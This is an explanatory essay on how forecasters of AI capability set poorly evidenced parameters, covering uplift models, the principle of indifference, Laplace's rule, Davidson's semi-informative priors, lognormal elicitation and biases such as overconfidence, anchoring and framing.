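# Estimating Poorly Evidenced Parameters in Forecasts of AI Capability

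## What goes into a forecast of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. In many of them, the forecaster writes down a model, meaning a set of equations, and puts numbers into it to calculate a date or a range of dates. These input numbers are called parameters. Some come from experiments and surveys. For others, there is little or no direct data, so the forecaster sets a value by intuition. That value is a guess, though it may be an educated one if the forecaster knows the field well. Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research depend on many such guesses.

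The models vary in how many parameters they have. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. By Thomas Kwa's count, it has 33 parameters. Kwa found it very complex and built a reduced version with 8. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published this version in February 2026 as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

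A structural assumption is a choice about a model's equations rather than the numbers that go into them. Both models use a logistic (S-shaped) curve for the share of work that AI can automate at each level of capability. Kwa's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no setting of the model's parameters can produce full automation. The AI Futures Project lets its curve for coding level off above 100%, by default at 105%. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling ensures that AI can do all of the coding at some level of capability. Structure and parameters can be hard to separate, though. Letting the curve cross 100% is a structural choice, but it requires choosing a number for where the curve levels off, and Kwa calls 105% somewhat arbitrary.

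### What the models track

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric. Researchers at METR timed human experts on a collection of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, the estimate was about 50 minutes. The time horizon of the best available model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success, which are shorter. Task length always refers to the human expert's working time, so an AI with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

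Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work. An uplift of 2 in coding means that programmers with AI do in one day what would take them two days without it. AI may help much more with writing code than with deciding which experiment to run, so uplift in coding will probably exceed uplift in AI research as a whole. Kwa relates uplift to automation using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the tasks and does them so fast that they take almost no time, people are left with 1 − *f* of the work, and the uplift is 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work therefore gives an uplift of 2, and automating 95% gives an uplift of 20.

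Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, *C* × *S* in Kwa's notation. It puts gains in computing power and software on one scale. In Kwa's model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and software efficiency grows 5-fold a year at the start of 2026, so effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year. The quantity is less well defined than it looks, because doubling software efficiency means reaching the same capability with half the training compute, and that requires a separate measure of capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem and adds that it is increasingly doubtful whether a single number for training compute can determine what a model can do.

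Forecasters extrapolate these quantities towards milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher as the point at which AI alone would serve a company better than the world's best human research team working without AI. Both definitions depend on what a company would choose, which benchmarks don't measure, so forecasters also have to decide which time horizon or uplift corresponds to each milestone.

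### Single values and distributions

A point estimate is a single value, such as an uplift of 2 or a date in May 2028. A distribution spreads probability over all the values the forecaster thinks possible, and forecasters usually summarise it by percentiles. The 10th percentile of an arrival date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened. The 50th percentile, or median, divides the probability in half. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a distribution for when the automated coder would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

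| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by five months at the 10th percentile and by forty years at the 90th. Nobody could work that out from their medians. (The forecasts dated quickly. By 10 November the group expected even the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, chiefly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.)

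Parameters can have distributions too. Kwa places the share of AI research tasks that AI could automate in January 2026 between 25% and 50%, which corresponds to an uplift between 1.33 and 2. Within that range Kwa uses a triangular distribution, in which probability rises in a straight line from one end to a peak, then falls in a straight line to the other end. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the model many times, each time with parameter values drawn at random from their distributions. This turns ranges for the inputs into a range for the date.

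### Measured, inferred and guessed

A measured parameter comes from observing the quantity itself. Time horizon is the standard example, though its measurements can be imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test suite contains few very long tasks and the best models have nearly exhausted it. The measurement also relies partly on estimates, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimated times for the other 26. Measurement was still a problem in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also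 getting harder to measure.

An inferred parameter takes its value from something that resembles the quantity in question. For many years, forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computing power artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) would need. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs per second to forecast its arrival in 2010, a date he moved to 2040 in 1999. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" started from the computation it would take to train a human brain and gave a median of 2050. Neuroscience can improve the figures for brains, but it cannot establish the analogy behind these forecasts, which is that a machine needs the same amount of computation.

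A guessed parameter has no direct data and no close analogue. The original AI Futures Model required a value for the time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder, but nobody has observed an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. According to the AI Futures Project, one of the forecasters cut the value in April 2026 from three years of human working time to one because a new AI model had been impressive, although the horizon itself had still not been measured.

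The people who build these models are open about their guesswork. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project told readers that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It invited anyone who disagreed to change them on the model's website. Kokotajlo said of the August 2026 forecasts, "I just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results."

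Kwa calls the inputs of the 8-parameter model "basically educated guesses", which came from other forecasting models and from asking around. Two forecasts that share a guess will tend to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that the guess is right. Kwa spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up, did not think much about the exact parameter values, and so puts little weight on the model's exact dates.

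The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that its forecasters might have subconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, except that Lifland saw the output of a simplified model of coding uplift before setting the uplift parameters.

### A forecast with three inputs

That simplified model is small enough to check by hand. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best simple way to predict when the automated coder will arrive. It assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so uplift minus one is the gain. The group considers steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many AI metrics, but expects the real trend to steepen as the milestone approaches.

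Let *u* be the present uplift, *d* the doubling time in months and *A* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. After *t* months the uplift is

1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Setting this equal to *A* and solving for *t* gives the wait:

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*A* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

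| Date | Months elapsed | Uplift minus one | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 21 | 19 | 20 |

The three inputs rest on very different evidence. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study against two higher estimates. The study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought was biased downward. An Anthropic staff survey had a geometric mean of 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. The doubling time begins with Anthropic staff surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, or about two months per doubling. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned a model well above the company's usual trend.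 Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had a subjective sense that growth was slower. The threshold of 20 comes from the full AI Futures Model, which gives 32 in the median case. The group thought 32 was somewhat too high because the model leaves out ways of using AI to code less efficiently than people do.

Even the current value of uplift is disputed. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) cites informal polls at Anthropic, where reported uplift reached 12 in October, and infers a much lower figure, about 1.3, from a survey of OpenAI researchers.

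The threshold also has a conceptual problem, which a reader raised in a comment on the August post. Evidence that AI speeds up human programmers, however much, does not show that it could work without them. Under Amdahl's law, people still do 5% of the original work at an uplift of 20. If that 5% is indispensable, a company that dismissed its programmers would produce no software, so it would not prefer to lose them and the AI would not meet the definition of an automated coder. The full model avoids this problem by letting its automation curve cross 100%, but the three-parameter version has no such curve and assumes the uplift of 20.

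The calculation still gives a date of May 2028, which looks the same as it would if all three inputs came from careful experiments. A reader can't tell from the date that the estimate of present uplift is based on a study and a survey, while the threshold is based only on another model's output and a judgement about how much to reduce it.

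## Choosing a starting distribution when there is almost no data

A forecasting model can't run until every parameter has a value or a distribution, even those nobody has measured. A prior is the distribution a forecaster gives a parameter before taking new evidence into account. Forecasters can ask experts for their judgement to get a prior. They can also follow a rule that converts ignorance into probabilities, so that two people who know equally little end up with the same numbers. Several such rules exist, but they give different priors for many quantities in AI forecasts.

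### The principle of indifference

The simplest rule gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one over another. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921, although he did not favour it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). It works well on some problems. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing else is known, each door has a probability of 1/3.

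The principle of indifference can give conflicting answers for continuous quantities because there is more than one way to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a 1989 example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. Applied to length, the principle gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most half a foot, because half of the range of lengths is below half a foot. But the cubes' faces have areas between 0 and 1 square foot, and a half-foot cube has a face of a quarter of a square foot, so applying the principle to area gives 1/4. Applying it to volume gives 1/8. The principle provides no way to choose between these three probabilities for the same event. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that the principle gives equal probability to propositions that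 are similar in a certain respect, and that the tricky part is to explain which respect counts.

The doubling time in an AI forecast has the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the gain from AI coding help doubles every 2 to 10 months. A flat distribution over the doubling time has a median of 6 months. But the forecaster could also describe the trend by its growth rate, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5 doublings a month. A flat distribution over the growth rate has a median of 0.3, or one doubling every 3.3 months. A log-uniform distribution, which is flat over the logarithm of the doubling time, has a median of 4.5 months.

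The choice affects the forecast. Kokotajlo's other two inputs are an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and an uplift of 20 at the milestone, which put the automated coder about 4.25 doublings away.

| Flat over | Median doubling time | Chance that it is under 4 months | Median date of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 25% | September 2028 |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 4.5 months | 43% | March 2028 |
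| Growth rate | 3.3 months | 63% | October 2027 |

The dates span eleven months, although all three rows start from exactly the same information.

### Attempts to repair it

A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, so the range from 2 to 4 months gets as much probability as the range from 4 to 8. This removes the conflict between doubling time and growth rate, because one is the reciprocal of the other and taking a reciprocal only reverses the logarithmic scale. The prior would also treat length, area and volume alike, because squaring or cubing a length only stretches that scale evenly.

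A log-uniform prior doesn't remove every conflict. Forecasters often state growth as a multiple per year, as Kwa does for software efficiency. A doubling time of 10 months is about 2.3-fold growth a year, and a doubling time of 2 months is 64-fold. A log-uniform prior over that multiple is the same as a flat prior over the growth rate, so the median doubling time is again 3.3 months. The median also depends on the chosen endpoints. Raising the upper limit from 10 months to 20 moves the log-uniform median from 4.5 months to 6.3. The range also needs a lower limit above zero, which the cube factory doesn't have.

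The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a more general approach. He argued that two problems involving the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. The forecaster lists the ways of restating a problem that leave it equivalent and looks for a distribution that none of them would change. Sometimes exactly one distribution qualifies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that as progress. But the forecaster still has to decide which restatements are equivalent, and the doubling time example shows that this isn't obvious.

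Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy, which extends indifference to cases of partial knowledge. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Two outcomes at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), while a 90–10 split has 0.33. The principle is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy that fits what the forecaster knows, such as an average. With a finite list of outcomes and no other knowledge, this gives the flat distribution again. With an infinite list, no flat distribution exists, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The forecaster must then add a constraint from outside, and no general theory determines which one. For a continuous quantity between fixed limits, the usual extension of the formula gives a distribution that is flat on whichever scale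 the forecaster has used, so the principle can't determine the distribution for the doubling time either.

Jeffreys priors solve the problem of scale. The forecaster first specifies how the parameter would generate data, then works out how sharply that data would distinguish each value of the parameter from nearby values. Statisticians call this the Fisher information, and the prior is proportional to its square root. A change of scale alters the Fisher information in just the way needed to keep the probabilities the same. For an event with an unknown chance *p* of happening, the prior is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. The forecaster still has to choose a model of the data, which is fairly easy for coin tosses but much harder for a parameter that nobody knows how to observe.

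Critics of indifference accuse it of extracting information from ignorance. Some of them would rather use a whole set of distributions than pick one.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace used indifference to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that *p* has a flat prior between 0 and 1. For any given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over the prior gives

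∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

The chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2) by the same calculation. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the next year fails too, given *n* failures so far:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of no success in the next *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

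Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021, published by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) applied the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

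Davidson did not believe this figure. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. With one attempt per year, it would therefore have given a 50% chance in 1956 of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects very rarely succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each attempt, falling to 83% if each lasts two years and rising to 99% if each lasts a month. After 64 years of failure this matters much less, and counting in months still gives 20% by 2036. The Jeffreys prior also starts at 50%, but gives 82% for the first ten years and about 11% by 2036.

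The rule also implies that the median further wait is about as long as the wait so far, so after 64 years of failure it is 65 more years. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for one more month. Most buildings last longer than that, so ignoring this leads to a bad guess.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson solved this by adding a little information to the prior. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and had since received only annual figures on the time, researchers and computing power going into AI, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. That person would know nothing about what AI systems could do, but would know that hard research problems take time. The resulting distribution, which Davidson called a semi-informative prior, has four inputs.

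The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, and Davidson's central value was 1/300 for a year of research.

The number of virtual successes controls how much the forecaster learns from failure. Laplace's rule works as if somebody had seen one success and one failure before the real attempts began. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there are 299 virtual failures instead. In general, if the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* failures is

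1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Suppose the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds starts at 1/100, and then 100 attempts fail. With one virtual success, the estimate drops to 1/200. With ten, it drops to 1/110, and with 0.1, it drops to 1/1100. Davidson thought the drop to 1/110 was too small and the drop to 1/1100 too large, and preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

The regime start time is the date from which failures to develop AGI count. Davidson mainly used 1956, but also tried 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a computer as powerful as a human brain. One could also start in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year since then equally would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that period. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the millennia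 before 1956 amounted to 139 modern years, and the chance was 3.1%.

The trial definition determines what counts as one attempt. An attempt can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. If either of these amounts grows quickly, one year can contain many attempts.

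With calendar years and one virtual success, the chance of AGI within *m* years after *n* failures is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's 16/81 again, or about 20%, while setting it to 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The two forecasts differ only because of the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
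|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The table is also relevant to a common argument at the time, that AGI must be far off because people had been trying and failing to build it for decades. In Davidson's framework, 64 years of failure can lower a very optimistic prior, but can't justify a forecast of 1% unless the forecaster believed before the research began that AGI would probably take many hundreds of years.

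### Reference classes

Davidson arrived at 1/300 by using four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. The idea is to find out how often cases in each group succeed, then choose a first-trial probability that would be reasonable for the group as a whole.

The one he considered most informative was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 past achievements of this kind, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so it makes research look easier than it is. Allowing for that, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic estimate was a 50% chance in the first 50 years, or about 1/50.

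Davidson based an upper limit for AGI on technologies that transformed work and society. He assumed that there have been two such events in history and that their likelihood in any year depends on that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general, so he set the limit at 1/130.

Davidson also tested the method on all the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. With a high first-trial probability, the method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. This suggested a ceiling of 1/100 for that probability, though he put very little weight on the exact figure.

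The best data came from mathematics, where the research group AI Impacts had found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. But Davidson considered this the least relevant of the four classes, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine these results, and wrote that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. The exercise left him suspicious of priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. He recommended grounding a prior in reference classes wherever possible.

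### From 4% to 8%

Davidson's central estimate of the chance by 2036 doubled from about 4% to 8% when he accounted for how fast the field was growing. He chose the first-trial probability for researcher-years so that the estimate would stay at about 4% if the number of AI researchers grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole. He put the actual growth at about 11%, which means more attempts per year and so a higher chance.

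Defining trials by computing power, which was growing faster still, gave about 15%. Part of this came from a log-uniform prior over the computation needed for AGI. Its lower limit was 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and its upper limit was 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson set aside a 20% chance that AGI would need more than the upper limit and spread the other 80% evenly over the 20 powers of ten between the limits, which gave each 4%. The largest training run by 2020 had already ruled out the lowest 2.7 powers of ten. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 15% if spending on the largest run rose to $100 million, and 29% if it rose to $100 billion.

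Davidson combined the different versions by giving each an initial weight, then reducing the weight of those that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by 2020. For example, suppose three versions start with equal weights and have first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these versions, the chances of no AGI in 64 years are 12%, 61% and 94%. Because no AGI appeared in that time, their weights become 7%, 36% and 56%. Davidson also gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and that weight grows with each year without AGI.

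| Estimate | First-trial probability (one year) | Starting weight: calendar years | Starting weight: researcher-years | Starting weight: computing power | Starting weight: AGI impossible | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/1000 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| Central | 1/300 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| High | 1/100 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 18% |

The high estimate also assumes a later start time and faster growth in researchers and spending. Davidson acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

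### Objections

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer of Davidson's report, identifies the reference classes and the upward adjustments from the other trial definitions as the most important part of the framework. This part is also the easiest to attack, because the rule was meant to avoid guessing and choosing the reference classes still requires a guess. Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply. A forecaster who treated AGI as similar to immortality would start with a probability far below 1/300.

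Davidson largely accepted this. He called his arguments from the reference classes fairly weak and the judgements behind them highly subjective, but argued that several weak arguments from different directions can still narrow the range. He thought it would be hard to justify a value above 1/50 or below 1/3000. He also denied that the method would make alchemy look likely, because alchemists had been failing for much longer, no serious scientific field was pursuing their goal, and there was more reason to think it impossible. Human beings, by contrast, show that general intelligence can exist. I find this defence reasonable, but the values Davidson considered defensible still give probabilities from 0.5% to 12% by 2036, even with calendar years and every other input held fixed.

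A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* at the forum LessWrong had a different complaint. The reader thought it made no sense to treat a "first trial" as clear-cut, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later trials, and called the result useless. The basic framework does imply that AGI was likelier in 1957 than in any later year, which is odd.

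Davidson had anticipated much of this in his report. A forecaster can set the first-trial probability by asking how likely success is over the first 50 or 100 years, so it doesn't have to describe a real event in 1957. Cutting time into smaller pieces then makes no real difference. Davidson also tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the chance of success starts near zero and rises. Keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%, he got a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036 with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the basic version.

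Those results depend on not knowing how many achievements remain. If three independent achievements remained, and researchers had tried and failed to reach each one for 64 years, Laplace's rule would give only a 0.8% probability of completing all three by 2036. Davidson left such cases out of the main estimate because they require a judgement about the state of AI research, which the person in isolation couldn't make.

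The most serious limitation is that the framework excludes evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021, when he thought it made the near-term probabilities too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He intended the 8% as a starting point that people would adjust using other evidence. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. That figure would be the same whether AI had stagnated or improved enormously in the intervening five years.

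## Turning judgement into recorded numbers

Reference classes helped Davidson set a prior, but he still had to choose the final number himself. Forecasters of AI capability often do this by writing down a range that they think probably contains the true value. A program then converts the range into a distribution. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses this method for most of its parameters. The forecast, which accompanied *AI 2027*, estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

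One of these parameters was the time AI would need to get from small codebases to large ones. Lifland guessed that this step was equivalent to a fourfold increase in codebase size, or two doublings, and that each doubling would take three months. He halved the resulting six months because other aspects of the work would not get harder at the same time. He then divided and multiplied the remaining three months by 6 to get a range of 0.5 to 18 months, which roughly matched his intuition.

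### From a range to a distribution

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon of AI systems doubles every 2.5 to 9 months. They weighed several trends from METR, with doubling times of 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. The range is an 80% interval, so it leaves a 10% chance that the true doubling time is below 2.5 months and a 10% chance that it is above 9.

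They turned most of their intervals into lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve. The bell curve is symmetrical, so its median is halfway between the logarithms of the two bounds. Converting back from logarithms gives the geometric mean of the bounds:

median = √(2.5 × 9) ≈ 4.7 months

The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are each 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

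σ = ln(9/2.5) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 0.50

For each run of the simulation, the program draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve and sets the doubling time to 4.7 × e^(0.5*z*) months. The resulting doubling times follow a lognormal distribution, so they are always positive. An ordinary bell curve with the same 80% interval would produce a doubling time below zero in about 1% of runs.

Converting a judgement into a distribution also adds claims that the forecaster never made. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. A lognormal with those bounds gives about a 1% chance that the requirement exceeds 60,000 years of human work. Lifland probably had no opinion about requirements that long, and that part of the distribution comes from the lognormal formula.

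Converting a forecast into a probability distribution can change the forecaster's median. FutureSearch, a company that supplied professional forecasters for the project, estimated how long AI would take to learn to work without outside feedback. Its median was 18.3 months and its 80% interval was 1.7 to 58 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up represents such estimates as lognormal distributions and sets each median to the geometric mean of the interval's bounds, which here is 9.9 months. If the simulation followed that rule for FutureSearch too, it nearly halved the company's median.

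The choice of formula does not always matter much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers for three year-probability pairs per milestone, then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three pairs. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that match the answers exactly, and the combined results barely changed.

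### Overconfidence and anchoring

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 43% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as their knowledge justified.

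If the interval for the doubling time had the same fault on a logarithmic scale, the correct interval would run from about 1 month to 23 months instead of 2.5 to 9. Nobody has shown that Lifland and Jurkovic are this overconfident, and general-knowledge questions differ from forecasts in a field the forecaster has studied for years. But the future would look very different with a doubling time of 1 month than with one of 23 months, so even much milder overconfidence would matter.

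Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number one has just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

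Forecasters of AI often start from an existing number and adjust it, as Kokotajlo did with the doubling time for coding uplift and the threshold for an automated coder. Using these starting points was sensible because they were relevant, unlike the numbers from the wheel in the anchoring experiment. The experiment only suggests that the adjustments may have been too small. To find out, somebody would have to give similar forecasters different starting points and compare their answers.

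### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when two versions of what seems to be the same question get different answers. One appeared in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

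An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. This makes the 69-year gap hard to explain as a difference between the two events. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Respondents may have seen less connection between tasks and occupations than the survey's designers did. Before giving dates for occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

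The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the probability of success within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, so using only one format would have changed it.

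AI Impacts also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which gave a median of 2073. This median is a reasonable summary of the survey, but it depends on treating two very different sets of answers as equally good measurements of one thing. A modeller using the survey to set a prior could defend 2047, 2073 or 2116.

The gap can be far larger for small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same institute, in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. A member of the institute replied that this was a problem with measuring very low probabilities, rather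 than with the wording of questions in general. That seems fair, and most parameters in timelines models are not tiny probabilities. But some inputs involve unlikely events, and forecasters should be wary of asking for those as percentages.

### When agreement comes from copying

Two forecasters who independently reach the same number provide more evidence than one. If both give an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale narrows the interval to about 3 to 7.5 months. If the second forecaster copied the first, the interval should stay at 2.5 to 9 months, but a list of parameter values would look the same in both cases.

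Lifland and Jurkovic both gave 0.5 to 18 months for the step to large codebases, with a median of 3 months. Jurkovic wrote that the reasoning was the same as Lifland's, so the two count as one estimate. FutureSearch gave its own reasons and estimated 2.4 to 33.9 months, with a median of 11 months. One was that the system might need to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes.

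Forecasters can also copy from earlier models. Davidson extended Cotra's work on biological anchors to model AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from speeding up research to surpassing people. When Lifland updated the *AI 2027* model in May 2025, he borrowed Davidson's assumption that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. Kwa later drew on other forecasting models for the inputs of the 8-parameter model. After a few such steps, a guess can appear in several publications and look like a consensus.

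In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods. They argue that the shift towards earlier dates in all three strengthens the signal. This argument has some force because the methods work differently, but survey respondents and prediction-market traders can read the models, and the modellers can read the surveys. They also say that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's. Such replication could help show whether a popular value is well supported.

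### The Sheffield framework

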